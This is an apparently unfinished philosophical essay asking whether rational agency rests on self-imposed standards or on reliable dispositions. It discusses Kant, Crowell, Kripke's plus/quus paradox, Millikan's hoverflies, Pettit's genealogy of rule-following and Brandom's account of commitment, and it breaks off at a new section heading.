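# Freedom as binding oneself: are rational agents made by standards they impose on themselves or by reliable dispositions?

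## What it means to be bound: force, habit, rules and commitments

In philosophy, self-binding means making oneself answerable to a standard by committing oneself to it. A chess player does this in a small way when she takes back an illegal move that nobody else had noticed, because she treats the move as a mistake and herself as responsible for correcting it. Philosophers in a tradition that began with Immanuel Kant in eighteenth-century Germany, including Martin Heidegger and the Americans Christine Korsgaard, Robert Brandom and John Haugeland, hold that this capacity separates rational agents from everything else that behaves in an orderly way. Critics reply that good character and dependable skill set rational agents apart without any self-imposed rule.

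The dispute is about what a person who holds to a standard has that a well-behaved machine or a well-trained animal may lack. It cannot be a better record of performance, because a thermostat keeps a room at twenty degrees more steadily than a person adjusting the valve by hand, and a guide dog is more dependable at the kerb than many pedestrians.

A norm, or standard, is something by which a performance can be correct or incorrect, even if no one meets it. If everyone arrives late, everyone has still missed the appointed time. A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way in certain circumstances, as glass tends to break when struck. The thermostat has a reliable responsive disposition, a steady tendency to respond differently to different temperatures. A disposition concerns what a thing will do rather than what it would be correct to do. People are subject to norms in several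 quite different ways.

### What still holds when someone stops caring

The philosopher Steven Crowell, in *Commitment* (2022), sorts the ways of being bound and asks whether each bond still holds when a person is indifferent to it. Fernández, García Martínez and Torralba, in *Ways of Being Bound*, the volume that contains Crowell's chapter, apply the word "bond" to emotional ties and the demands of truth as well as to moral duties.

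Physical force is the simplest way of being bound. Ulysses tied to the mast and a convict on a chain gang cannot get away, but their restraints do not change what either man ought to do, and they bind him only until they break. Rousseau makes the political version of this point in *The Social Contract* (1762) with the example of a robber. The robber's pistol can make a traveller hand over his purse, but a traveller who finds a way to keep it has failed in no duty. Rousseau argues that if force created right, the right would lapse as soon as anyone could disobey and get away with it.

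Love binds a person more deeply. Nobody falls in love by deciding to, and devotion gives a purpose to much of what the lover freely does. But love no longer binds someone who has fallen out of it. A different kind of bond may remain, since a son who has come to dislike his father may still owe him a visit in hospital. This is the first bond in Crowell's series that seems to persist whatever the person feels, which raises the question of where such a bond could come from.

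Custom is one candidate for what binds people. Crowell uses the word to mean what people in a community normally do and expect of each other, and it shapes everyone long before they could agree to it. But a non-conformist may know exactly what her neighbours expect, not mind their stares, and deny that their expectations have any authority over her. Crowell thinks the custom then no longer binds her.

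Positive law, the law that a legislature or ruler has laid down, adds officials and punishment. Punishment alone is force, like the robber's pistol, and a revolutionary who is indifferent to prison and thinks the regime illegitimate is in much the same position as the non-conformist. If she is wrong about the regime, the law would bind her despite her indifference, but it would do so because it is legitimate, and its legitimacy needs a source. If the source is nature or God, one can ask why anyone should obey either. The source might instead be the citizens' own wills, so that a law binds people only where its authority reflects their own.

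That second thought leads Crowell to the promise, the simplest bond that people make for themselves. Suppose a man has promised to help a friend move house and wakes up on the day not caring. He still has the obligation and is about to break it; changing his mind has not given him a new law. David Hume found this so odd that he compared promising to transubstantiation, in which a form of words is supposed to change the nature of a thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Promises* (2008) discusses his puzzlement alongside other views. Thomas Hobbes thought promises bind people only through fear of what follows when they break them, which would make promising another case of being bound by force. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart held that a promise gives the other party temporary authority over one matter in the promiser's life. Hart's view fits the house move rather well,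 since only the friend can release the man from his promise. So although promises are good evidence that a voluntary act can create a bond that outlasts the wish to keep it, they are much weaker evidence that a person can create one alone.

Crowell's test needs care because a norm can apply to people without giving them any reason to follow it. A guest who eats peas off his knife breaks the rules of etiquette, however little he cares about them, but his indifference puts in doubt whether he has a reason to eat differently. Schaab, in *Binding Oneself*, uses "bind" in this stronger sense: a duty binds if it provides a normative reason to comply, that is, a consideration that really counts in favour of complying. Indifference does not show that a duty fails to bind in this sense, since people are often indifferent to reasons they have. Fernández and colleagues start from the thought that our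 bonds partly define who we are whether or not we acknowledge them.

Thompson (2016) gives the hardest example in *Normative Binding*. A man reasons that some refugees are rapists, so all refugees are dangerous. When told that this is a fallacy, he answers that he does not care about the norms of reason. Prison or a million dollars might change what he says, but neither would show him why he should care, and an argument would rely on the norms he has rejected. His indifference does not make his inference any better. If indifference freed people from every norm, he would be beyond criticism.

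### A planet, a dog and a geometer

Kant, in *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* (1785), now better known as the *Groundwork*, says that everything in nature works according to laws, but only rational beings can act according to their conception of laws. A planet is the standard example. Its orbit conforms to the laws of mechanics, but those laws describe how it moves and do not set a standard for it to meet. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, it was not violating a standard. Astronomers looked for another planet that would explain the deviation, and found Neptune.

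A dog trained to heel can do it badly. The trainer has used a lead and biscuits to give it a disposition to walk at the left knee, and it gets this wrong if it surges ahead. But the trainer sets the standard. The dog would have learned to walk on the right just as readily if the trainer had rewarded that, and it need have no view about which side is correct. Thompson makes a similar point about a lion that takes over a pride and kills the cubs. No moral norm applies to the lion, so it can do neither right nor wrong, and we have nothing to forgive. Likewise, a parrot that squawks "2+2=5" has made no error in arithmetic.

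Thompson recalls that his teachers used to strap him for wrong answers in geometry. As an adult he still has to answer that the angles of a plane triangle add up to two right angles, but no longer because he fears the strap. He follows the rule because he takes it to be correct. He would count any different answer as a mistake, including his own, and a flaw in the proof would give him reason to reconsider. New rewards might change what he says in class, but they would not affect whether the answer is right.

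Animals may still be subject to norms. Thompson himself believes that all living things, even amoebas, are subject to functional, organic norms. The contrast is between being subject to a standard and taking something as a standard, and it leaves open how far a dog might be able to take something as a standard.

Much human rule-following falls between the dog's and the geometer's. Suppose a clerk returns forms filled out in green ink because the office has always done so. He can state the rule and will correct a new colleague who breaks it, but when asked what is wrong with green ink, he can only say that this is how people do it here. This is called acquiescence, which means going along with norms that others have set without taking responsibility for them. Heidegger thought it the usual human condition and called its subject *das Man*, the anonymous "anyone" who does what one does. Some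 acquiescence is surely harmless, since nobody has time to examine every rule. But for those who tie agency to self-binding, the clerk is a more awkward case than the thermostat. He plainly understands the rule he follows, so they have to explain what he is missing.

### Ulysses at the mast

Economists and political theorists use "self-binding" for something else. In the preface to *Ulysses Unbound*, the social theorist Jon Elster describes an earlier essay of his as a discussion of "precommitment or self-binding", as if the two were the same, but they are better kept apart. Precommitment means removing one's own future options, or making them harder to choose, to control what one will do later.

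Ulysses is the classic example. The goddess Circe has warned him that the Sirens' song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew plug their ears with wax and tie him to the mast, so that he can listen without steering for the rocks. The plan works, and Paglieri, in *Ulysses’ will*, counts this kind of strategy as real self-control, though not as willpower. But being tied up puts Ulysses under no obligation, so he does nothing wrong when he strains against the rope. If a knot slipped and he swam for the island, he would be foolish, but he would not have broken a promise.

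If he is instead left untied and promises the crew that he will hold the course, he can still turn the ship. The only change is that turning it would now wrong the men who relied on him. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says that promises and decisions close options "normatively speaking".

In Homer's story, Ulysses orders his crew to ignore his later pleas, and then he pleads with them. Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, an essay that shares its title with Elster's book, asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. This is a question about authority. Tying him more tightly would keep him on board, but the crew would still have to decide which of his orders to obey.

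Everyday arrangements often combine a penalty with a promise. Suppose a smoker gives a friend five hundred pounds, which he will forfeit if he smokes again. This only makes smoking expensive. If he has also promised the friend not to smoke, smoking would be wrong too, and it would still be wrong if the friend lost the money.

Private resolutions are the difficult case, because nothing physically restrains the person and no one else is party to the commitment. *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self* (2010) treats choosing, intending and resolving as commitments to oneself, and promising and pledging as commitments to others. According to *Making Up One's Self* (2002), a Harvard dissertation, commitments to oneself do not causally restrain later action or change the situation in which the person later chooses. They do not even give the person a reason to act as they decided, and they settle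 what the person does only if he or she renews them when the time comes. A defender of self-binding need not go that far, but must still answer the suspicion that undertakings made to oneself do not bind at all, an idea Rousseau already knew as a legal maxim.

### Two senses of freedom

Binding oneself may mean giving up freedom in one sense of the word, but philosophers of self-binding have in mind the freedom to rule oneself. In a 1958 essay, Isaiah Berlin called the absence of outside obstacles negative liberty and control over one's own life positive liberty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003) describes a driver who turns left at a fork and right at a crossroads, with no roadblocks and nobody forcing her. She is hurrying to the tobacconist before it closes because of an addiction she longs to be rid of, and she will probably miss a train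 to an appointment she cares about. She has plenty of negative liberty but lacks positive liberty, because she cannot rule herself.

Rousseau wrote that whoever merely follows his appetites is a slave, and that liberty is "obedience to a law which we prescribe to ourselves". Kant built his ethics on the same idea. He held that people are subject only to laws they give themselves, which must also be fit to hold for everyone, and he called this autonomy. Long before Berlin, he also distinguished negative freedom, in which the will is independent of outside causes, from positive freedom, in which the will is a law to itself.

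Berlin distrusted this tradition. Once we divide the driver into a higher self that keeps appointments and a lower one that wants cigarettes, other people can claim to speak for the higher self and coerce her in its name. Rousseau wrote that a citizen who refuses to obey the general will shall be "forced to be free". Berlin was concerned with political oppression, but his warning also applies to theories of agency. Anyone who speaks of a self-given law needs to explain what makes it the person's own, rather than a law that wiser people think she would choose.

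Three claims are in dispute. The most basic is that a person can bind herself to a standard that continues to apply when she would rather it did not. Korsgaard and others in the Kantian tradition also claim that holding oneself to standards is what makes someone an agent. Haugeland claims that intelligence itself needs such commitment, so that a system without it would not understand anything, however well it performed. One can consistently believe that people bind themselves and that agency rests on character and skill, or accept Korsgaard's view of agency and find Haugeland's view of intelligence much too strong. But the claims about agency and intelligence both depend on the first claim. If nobody can bind himself, they imply that there are no agents and no intelligence, and it would be more sensible to reject them than to accept that conclusion.

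## Why a reliable disposition may not amount to a standard

One way to avoid the puzzles about self-binding is to explain standards through dispositions alone. Perhaps someone who holds to a standard simply has a steady tendency to behave as it requires and to correct any lapses. The chess player who takes back her illegal move would then differ from a thermostat only in having more complicated dispositions. The best-known argument against this proposal comes from *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), by the American philosopher Saul Kripke, which develops a problem he found in Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work. Kripke's subject is meaning rather than freedom, but the problem arises for anything that people can do correctly or incorrectly.

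### Plus and quus

Suppose Jones has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Everyone has some limit of this kind, and Kripke chooses a low one for convenience. She now works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic objects that, given what she has always meant by "plus", she should have answered 5. According to the sceptic she never meant addition. She meant "quus", a function that Kripke defines like this:

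x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

All of Jones's past sums fit both functions. When she wrote 30 + 12 = 42, her answer was right for both plus and quus. So even if she wants to go on using the word as before, nothing in her past answers favours 125 over 5.

Kripke calls the sceptic's suggestion wild, but if it is false, some fact about Jones must make it false. Boghossian (1989) points out in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, a survey of the debate that Kripke's book started, that the sceptic lets Jones consult every fact about her past behaviour, her mind and her body, so she isn't hampered by a bad memory or a lack of evidence. If she still cannot find what makes her "plus" mean addition, it looks as if nothing does. In that case 125 is not the correct answer and 5 is not a mistake.

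Jones will probably protest that she learned a method rather than extrapolating from examples. To add two heaps of marbles, she puts them together and counts the result. But the sceptic can ask what she meant by "count". Perhaps she meant a procedure that matches ordinary counting for small heaps but gives 5 for larger ones. If she explains how to count, the sceptic can reinterpret that explanation, and every further explanation she gives. A mental image of a green sample would not fix what she means by "green" either. Suppose we call a thing "grue" if it is green before a certain date and blue afterwards. Until that date, the sample is both green and grue, so the image fits either meaning.

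### What Jones would have said

So far Jones has appealed only to things that actually happened, but she can also appeal to what she would have done. Before anyone asked her about 68 + 57, she already had a disposition to answer 125, which seems to rule out quus.

Kripke first answers that Jones's dispositions are limited too. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them, so she has no disposition to add them. The sceptic can redefine quus so that it differs from addition only for such numbers, and everything she is disposed to do will again fit both functions. The philosopher Simon Blackburn replied that ordinary dispositions also cover endless cases that nobody could test. A glass is disposed to break if struck on Alpha Centauri, although it would decay long before it got there.

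In 1989 Boghossian cautiously sided with Blackburn on this point. Physicists accept the ideal gas laws without knowing everything that would be true of ideal gases, so perhaps we can accept that Jones would give the sum if she had enough time and memory. He granted that some idealisations are illegitimate, since a tortoise can't overtake a hare just because it could if it were much bigger and faster. But he thought it was up to Kripke to show that Jones's case is like the tortoise's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) reports that Boghossian had changed his mind by 2015. The glass could break on Alpha Centauri without being any different, whereas Jones might need a brain the size of the universe to add the largest numbers. With a brain like that she would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but nobody infers from this that she is capable of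 becoming world champion.

People can also be disposed to make mistakes. The encyclopedia describes Smith, who regularly forgets to carry and gives 28 as the sum of 19 and 19. If Smith means by "plus" whatever function matches her answers, then she is correctly performing some other operation rather than adding badly. In Boghossian's example, a person calls horses "horse" but on a dark night also applies the word to a horsey-looking cow. On the crudest dispositional theory, a word means whatever its user is disposed to apply it to, so this person's word means "horse or cow" and she has made no mistake. She could never make one, because the theory defines the correct use of a word as however she is disposed to use it.

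Kripke's deepest complaint is about the gap between what Jones will do and what she should do. If she means addition, she should answer 125, even when she is too tired to get it right. Some philosophers think that meaning something by a word obliges a person to use it in a certain way. Others, including Boghossian in his later work, doubt this. In his 1989 survey he makes a more modest claim, that a word with a meaning has conditions of correct use and that we ought to be able to work these out from whatever gives the word its meaning. This claim is enough for Kripke's argument. Someone who calls a cow a horse has said something false whether or not she had any reason to speak truly. Similarly, the guest who eats peas off his knife has broken a rule of etiquette whether or not he had any reason to follow it. So if the argument works, it shows that dispositions do not determine what is correct,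 but it does not yet show why anyone is bound by what is correct.

### Better conditions

A defender of dispositions can concede that the crude theory is hopeless and appeal instead to what the whole community is disposed to say. Smith's 28 then counts as wrong because other people answer 38. This works for individual slips, but many mistakes have causes that affect everyone. Boghossian points out that a cow that can fool him on a dark night could equally fool 17,000 people just like him. If the community's dispositions settle what "horse" means, the word still means "horse or cow".

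A more promising suggestion is to count only the dispositions that people have in conditions so good that they cannot go wrong. What someone says of cows at midnight would then have no bearing on what she means. Boghossian objects that nobody can describe these conditions without already using the notion of meaning or belief. In his example, a man called Neil has good light and good eyesight but may still take a currawong, an Australian bird, for a magpie because he thinks that is what magpies look like. Or he may think that all the birds nearby are magpies, or that the Pope has called this one a magpie and is always right. Endlessly many background beliefs could mislead him. To exclude them all, the theorist would have to say what makes a state of Neil's a belief about magpies or about the Pope, which is what the theory was meant to explain.

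In 2020 the philosopher Jared Warren made a new proposal: Jones means addition if she is stably disposed to give the sum in nearly all normal situations, where "normal" means that she is clear-headed (sober, rested and not breathing anything that affects her mind). He states these conditions without mentioning meaning. The encyclopedia's objection is that Jones might mean some quus-like function and be giving the sum by mistake, and Warren's conditions do not rule this out. Warren could fairly reply that the objection assumes what he denies, that what Jones means can differ from what she is disposed to say when clear-headed. Smith looks like a harder case for him, because people can forget to carry even when they are sober.

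The appeal to good conditions therefore weakens Kripke's argument without defeating it. His point about error refutes the crude theory, but defenders of the improved theories can answer it if they can say which dispositions determine meaning without presupposing what the person means. Boghossian thinks nobody can do this, but he allows that if someone did, perhaps by describing the proper functioning of the mind, the gap between "will" and "should" might close as well.

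Boghossian also faults Kripke's sceptic for concluding that nobody means anything. He argues that the failure of dispositional theories shows at most that we cannot explain the content of thoughts in more basic terms. Jones's thought may simply be about addition, with no further fact that makes it so.

He observes that following a rule, in the ordinary sense, is intentional, which creates a difficulty for believers in self-binding. To castle correctly in chess, a player has to see where the pieces stand and know what the rule permits in that position. She must already have thoughts, which can be true or false. Self-imposed rules therefore cannot be the source of all standards of correctness, since anyone who resolves to use "plus" for addition must already be able to think about addition. If all thought depends on self-binding, as Haugeland's claim about intelligence suggests, self-binding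 cannot consist in giving oneself a formulated rule.

### The parrot and the thermostat

Brandom applies the argument to creatures and devices that nobody credits with concepts. A trainer teaches a parrot to squawk "That's red" at red things, and a thermostat turns on the heating when the room gets cold. Both have reliable responsive dispositions and may sort their cases as well as a person who says "That's red" or "It's cold in here". Brandom thinks that whether a theory of concepts stresses what concept-users share with other things or what sets them apart shapes the whole theory, and he stresses the differences. Unlike the parrot, a person who makes a claim is, as Brandom (2018) puts it, committing herself, and others can ask what entitles her to the commitment.

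It is hard to say that the parrot and the thermostat follow even simple rules, because their past behavior can fit more than one rule. Suppose a visitor holds an ice cube against the thermostat in a warm room and the heating comes on. The thermostat has made a mistake if its rule is to heat when the room is cold, but it has worked correctly if its rule is to heat when the sensor is cold. Its past behavior fits both rules, because until now the sensor has been cold only when the room was cold. We call this a mistake because the people who installed the thermostat wanted a warm room.

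*Indeterminacy and Norm-Grounding in Brandom* (2020) presents the gerrymandering objection to regularism, the view that a norm is nothing more than a regularity in behaviour. The objection is that any finite run of performances fits infinitely many norms. It is named after the practice of redrawing electoral boundaries to get the result one wants. If a parrot squawks "That's red" at an orange cushion, we can say that it has broken the rule for "red". But we can also redraw the rule to include orange cushions, and nothing in the parrot's behaviour rules this out.

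Writing the rules down does not solve the problem, for much the same reason that Jones's instructions to herself did not. Brandom calls the view that rules are always explicit principles "regulism". Huemer (2020), in *Rule-governed Practices in the Natural World*, recalls an argument against it by Wilfrid Sellars, an American philosopher on whose work Brandom builds. People cannot have created the first language by stating its rules, because they would have needed a language to state them. Children also speak correctly before they study grammar, and people played football before anyone wrote a rulebook.

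So some standards must exist in what people do before anyone states them, without being mere patterns in what people do. Brandom locates these standards in how people treat one another's performances as correct or incorrect. This helps only if treating something as incorrect is more than a habit of disapproving of it, since a series of disapprovals also fits many rules. *Indeterminacy and Norm-Grounding in Brandom* argues that Brandom has to explain what these attitudes are without tacitly relying on the content they are supposed to explain. The gerrymandering objection therefore counts against any theory that stops at regularities, including regularities in how people reward and punish.

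### The bird and the butterfly

In "Truth and Rule-Following", Haugeland considers and rejects an account of truth based on biological function. Because nobody had to install living things, they might seem to have a stronger claim than thermostats to standards of their own. A heart that does not pump blood, for example, is defective whatever anyone wants from it.

Toribio (2008), in *Normativity*, illustrates the difference between rules that describe and rules that govern with an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him, writing down whatever he buys. The two lists may be identical at the end. But if the detective writes "milk" when the man picks up cream, the mistake is in the detective's list, and changing a word will fix it. If the shopping list says "milk" and the man picks up cream, the mistake is in what he did, and changing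 the list would not fix it. A record of someone's dispositions is like the detective's list, because the record needs correcting when it fails to match what the person does.

Haugeland grants that biology provides something like a governing rule, because it distinguishes an organ that works from one that does not, but he objects that an animal in perfect working order could never be wrong about anything. He imagines a species of insect-eating bird that evolved where most yellow butterflies are poisonous and most others are not, and that has developed a mechanism for detecting and avoiding yellow butterflies. If a healthy bird, in good light, refuses a rare harmless yellow butterfly, Haugeland sees no grounds for saying that it mistook the butterfly for a poisonous one, because the bird responds to yellow and the butterfly is yellow. The bird also makes no misjudgement if it eats a rare poisonous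 orange butterfly. In his view, the response can "mean" only whatever normally triggers it in normal birds.

The example matters to Haugeland because people can be in good health, agree with all their neighbours, and still be wrong about the world. *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution*, which discusses his book, notes that naturalistic theories of thought have particular trouble explaining how a whole group can misidentify something. Haugeland thinks social custom cannot explain it either, and appeals instead to people's commitment to standards that things themselves must meet.

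Toribio thinks he has been too lenient with biological theories in one way and has underestimated them in another. She agrees that malfunction differs from misrepresentation. If she falls because an optical illusion makes her see ten steps outside her house when there are twelve, her eyes and brain may be working properly, but she has misrepresented the steps. If she falls because of arthritis, she may have seen all twelve. But she thinks biological theories can accommodate cases like the illusion.

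The bird is such a case. Its species has come to use yellow as a sign of poison, and the sign is right when it helps the bird feed safely. If the bird avoids the harmless yellow butterfly, it loses a meal, and if it eats the orange one, it is poisoned. In both cases its mechanism is working properly, but its surroundings mislead it. Toribio calls this "mindless misrepresentation", and nobody can hold the bird responsible for it.

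Toribio argues that biological theories cannot explain what she calls cognitive errors, which are mistakes that the person who makes them should have avoided. Her example is Joe, a trained logician. He knows that London is larger than Paris and has just learned from a reliable source that Paris is larger than St. Louis, yet he asserts that St. Louis is larger than London. His assertion would be false even if he never had any dealings with these cities and never suffered from his mistake. Other people can ask him for his reasons, and he can see for himself that his reasons do not support what he said.

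She finds the same three cases in criminal law. An old woman with dementia suffocates her granddaughter, whom she takes for a wild animal. The law excuses her because her mind is not working properly. Ngok Keir, a Sudanese man, heard a noise in a grain field, thought it was a monkey and threw his fishing spear, killing a woman who was harvesting. His mind was working well, monkeys often raided those fields, and the court found him not guilty. An ordinary criminal has neither excuse, and the law holds him responsible.

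Toribio borrows a point from the philosopher Charles Taylor to explain why biology cannot account for Joe's kind of error. Saying "I'm sorry" after a quarrel may be the right thing to do because it brings two people back together, but it does so because of what the words mean. A loud explosion down the street might also make them forget the quarrel, and in that sense setting one off would be right, but the explosion would not mean anything. Biological theories explain what makes a signal right entirely by what it achieves, so they can explain the bird's signal but not the apology.

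Toribio's reply undermines much of Haugeland's argument by showing that a healthy animal can be wrong. His claim that an animal cannot be answerable for being wrong survives, and it is closer to what philosophers of self-binding need. Her use of blame to mark the boundary is less convincing. Nobody blamed Keir, but his mistake was quite unlike the bird's. He believed there was a monkey in the field, had reasons he could give in court, and would have known at once that he was wrong if he had seen the woman. People often hold false beliefs without being to blame for them. The better test is whether someone can be asked for reasons and can take the answer as bearing on what to think, and Keir passes it as easily as Joe.

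### What the hoverfly is for

Toribio takes much of her picture of biological theories from the American philosopher Ruth Millikan, who offered a direct solution to Kripke's problem. In *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox* (1990), Millikan agrees with Kripke that dispositions cannot solve the problem, and appeals to purposes instead. The purpose of a heart is to pump blood, because hearts still exist as a result of past hearts pumping blood. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but this is not their purpose, because the noise does not explain why they have survived.

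Her main example is the male hoverfly, which hovers in one place and darts off to intercept any passing female. Biologists have found that he turns through an angle fixed by the image on his retina, instead of flying straight at her. The turn equals the image's angle from the centre, minus a tenth of its speed across the retina in degrees per second, plus or minus 180 degrees. If the image is at 60 degrees and moving at 100 degrees per second, this gives 60 − 10 − 180, a turn of 130 degrees in the opposite direction. The fly surely does no arithmetic, but his ancestors caught females because they turned this way, so doing so is one of his biological purposes.

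Millikan then constructs a "quoverfly" rule to match quus. Suppose no female has ever happened to pass at an angle that made her image cross a male's retina clockwise at between 500 and 510 degrees per second. The quoverfly rule is the same as the hoverfly rule, except that it requires the male to stay put when an image crosses his retina that way. It fits every successful chase in history, but no hoverfly ever caught a female *because* of the exception, so the exception plays no part in explaining why hoverflies exist. Millikan compares a red coat with a fur lining, which keeps her warm because it is fur-lined, not because it is fur-lined and red. Even if all hoverflies had a blind spot for those speeds, and so were disposed to stay put, staying put would be a failure to fulfil their purpose.

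This gives Millikan a standard that an animal's behaviour can fail to meet, which the dispositional theories lacked. A blind male has no disposition to make the turn but still has the purpose of making it. Any hoverfly is disposed to squash when someone treads on it, but squashing is not one of its purposes. When a healthy male sets off after a distant bird, he turns correctly for the image on his retina but fails in the further purpose of catching a female. The purpose can also apply to situations that no hoverfly has ever been in.

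Animals can also acquire new purposes by learning. Rats avoid foods that taste like something they ate shortly before falling ill. A rat that gets sick after eating soap acquires the purpose of avoiding soap, even if no rat has ever eaten soap before, and even if the soap was harmless and an infection caused the illness. Millikan holds that human rule-following is rooted in purposes of this kind. As MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes explain, applying this view to Kripke's example suggests that following the rule for quus was not what allowed our predecessors to survive and pass anything on.

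If she is right, Kripke's argument from error fails against biological purposes, and nature includes facts about what things are supposed to do as well as what they will do. Her answer to the point about very large numbers depends on her explicit assumption that the hoverfly rule really is simpler than the quoverfly rule, and not just simpler to us. This is plausible for flies and coats but less clearly so for arithmetic, since the ability to do sums too long to read didn't help anyone's ancestors survive. The American philosopher David Lewis similarly argued that addition is a more natural thing to mean than quaddition, but Boghossian doubts that any one notion of naturalness covers both mathematical functions and the properties that scientists study.

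Millikan does not address the part of the argument about the animal's relation to its purpose. A hoverfly cannot judge that he turned the wrong way. Nor does having a biological purpose give anyone a reason to fulfil it. Millikan herself points out that a rat that got sick after eating corn will have the purpose of avoiding corn even if it will starve without it. A person in the rat's position could ask whether to keep avoiding corn, and explaining how she acquired the aversion would not answer her question.

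### Learning that one can be wrong

Pettit, in *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-following*, tries to explain how creatures could get from the rat's position to the person's. He thinks that to follow a rule, one must consciously try to conform to it and realise that one may fail. People often act from habit, but Pettit thinks they remain in control as long as they would notice something amiss. He compares them to a cowboy who strolls behind the herd, singing, and steps in only when an animal strays.

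Pettit imagines "humanoids", creatures like us who do not yet follow rules, and asks what would lead them to start. They begin with dispositions, responding to tools, games and dangerous animals as reliably as a trained pigeon pecks at triangular doors of any colour or size. Pettit agrees with Kripke that such dispositions are not enough for rule-following. In his terms, the pattern is represented *in* the pigeon but not *for* it, because the pigeon can notice that a door is triangular but cannot think about triangularity and try to find more of it.

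The humanoids also do things together, as small children do when they build a tower or roll a ball back and forth. To hunt together, they have to think about the kind of animal they are after, and a name for it helps, say "tigroo". Now they can attend to a pattern as well as respond to it. But they still cannot be wrong about it. If one of them calls an animal a tigroo and another does not, they may shrug and each keep using the word as they are inclined to.

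Teaching changes this, because a teacher and a learner both assume there is a single thing to be learned. When they disagree about whether an animal is a tigroo, one of them must be mistaken, so they look for something that could have misled one side, such as distance, bad light or poor eyesight. If most others agree with the teacher, the learner has some reason to think he is the one mistaken. He gives way because he takes their agreement as evidence about the animal, not just to keep the peace. But the majority may be wrong too. Pettit mentions a recent suggestion that earlier generations could not see violet properly, which would explain why painters hardly used it before the 1860s.

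By this stage each humanoid relies on its own dispositions to pick out tigroos and also treats those dispositions as liable to error. Pettit compares the humanoids to friends who know the way across a mountain park through dispositions they are ready to correct, although none of them could draw a map. At each landmark the friends have a fairly reliable sense of where to go next, and when one of them goes astray, the others put him right.

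Pettit's account removes the suspicion that rule-following needs something outside nature. If he is right, conditioning, cooperation and teaching are enough to explain it, and all three are familiar to psychologists. The account does less to answer the sceptic about plus and quus. The humanoids go on in the same way because they share dispositions, but like Jones's, those dispositions do not cover numbers too large for any of them. The British philosopher Alexander Miller has also suggested that the account may be circular, since it could presuppose the rule-following it is meant to explain. The danger seems greatest when teacher and learner assume that they are after the same pattern. Pettit replies that they need not think this explicitly and need only act as if it were true, perhaps without realising that they do. They then don't have to follow one rule in order to learn another, but the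 account again relies heavily on dispositions.

Kripke's claim that a bare disposition cannot guide anyone still stands, since Pettit builds his account on it. Pettit adds a readiness to correct one's dispositions in response to other people and the facts, but a person can have this readiness without having chosen the standard or having to answer for it. The clerk who returns forms filled out in green ink is fully open to correction in this way, because he would readily admit his mistake if he let one through.

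## Kant and Brandom: freedom as the power to make oneself responsible

The clerk with the green-ink rule seems to lack responsibility for the rule, and Kant, as Brandom reads him, begins with responsibility. Anyone who judges that something is so, or who acts on purpose, has already made herself answerable for that judgment or act. In his Woodbridge lectures, *Animating Ideas of Idealism*, Brandom calls this perhaps Kant's deepest idea and builds a theory of freedom on it. He admits that he ignores much that mattered to Kant and to G. W. F. Hegel, Kant's most influential successor, so the Kant of the lectures is partly Brandom's own construction.

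### The cat on the mat

In *Action, Norms, and Practical Reasoning*, Brandom (1998) credits Kant with asking how concepts bind us, where Descartes had asked how firmly we grasp them. Someone who says that the animal in the garden is a fox applies a rule that determines what else she must accept and what would show that she was wrong. On this reading, thinkers differ from planets because they are responsible for their judgments and actions, not because they contain a special mental substance.

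Thompson gives an example in *Normative Binding*. A woman believes that her cat is on the mat, but she glimpses a black streak and is inclined to say that the cat has run out of the door. She cannot simply add this belief to the first. She can attribute the streak to a floater in her eye, or stop believing that the cat is on the mat. If she tried to keep both beliefs, she would not have committed herself to anything about where the cat is. The concept of a cat, rather than formal logic alone, rules out a cat that is both on the mat and outside, because a cat is a physical thing and cannot be in two places at once.

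A notebook could contain both sentences without anything being wrong with it, but the woman has to resolve the conflict between them. Brandom says that a judger has to weed out conflicting commitments and accept what follows from the ones she keeps. If she believes the cat has gone out, for example, she should accept that the fish on the kitchen counter is safe from it. She should also be ready to give reasons for what she believes, such as that she felt fur brush past her ankle.

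If her husband believes that the cat is still on the mat, they disagree, but neither is inconsistent. The demand for consistency applies to each person's commitments separately, and Brandom uses this to define a self as whatever has to keep one such set of commitments in order. Kant calls this order the "unity of apperception". Most people keep it rather badly, but they are still rational in Brandom's sense because they are open to criticism for their lapses. Korsgaard makes a related claim about action, that people make themselves into agents by holding to standards.

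Brandom thinks the same work explains how beliefs come to be about things. If the woman calls one animal a dog and another a fox, her judgements don't conflict, but they would if she called a single animal both. So when she treats two judgements as incompatible, she treats them as being about the same object, and which of them is correct depends on what that object is like. She is responsible *for* her judgement and responsible *to* the animal it is about. This is meant to explain only what it is to take a thought to be about some object or other, and Brandom concedes that it does not tell us which object a given thought is about.

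Kant came to this view by finding a fault in the logic he inherited, which held that to judge is to join two concepts, such as "cat" and "outside". Someone who says "If the cat is outside, the fish is safe" joins those concepts without judging that the cat is outside. We therefore need to distinguish what a person judges from her act of committing herself to it. Philosophers now call these the content and the force of a judgement, terms they take from the German logician Gottlob Frege.

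Just as a belief commits a person to something's being true, an intention commits her to making something true. In one of Brandom's examples, a man reasons that only opening his umbrella will keep him dry, so he will open it. In another, a bank employee reasons that he is going to work, so he will wear a tie. Followers of Hume would say that this reasoning must also rely on some desire, such as a wish to stay dry. Brandom thinks the reasoning is good without an added desire, although further facts could undermine it, for example if the man with the umbrella loved dancing in the rain. The bank employee's job gives him a reason to wear a tie, whatever he would like to wear.

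Brandom's account also relies on dispositions. Unless people were reliably disposed to do what they commit themselves to, their intentions would never lead them to move an arm or open an umbrella. But he thinks the movement is an action only because it responds to a commitment that the person acknowledges. She can undertake that commitment without having a good reason for it, just as people can believe things they are not entitled to believe.

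### Coming of age

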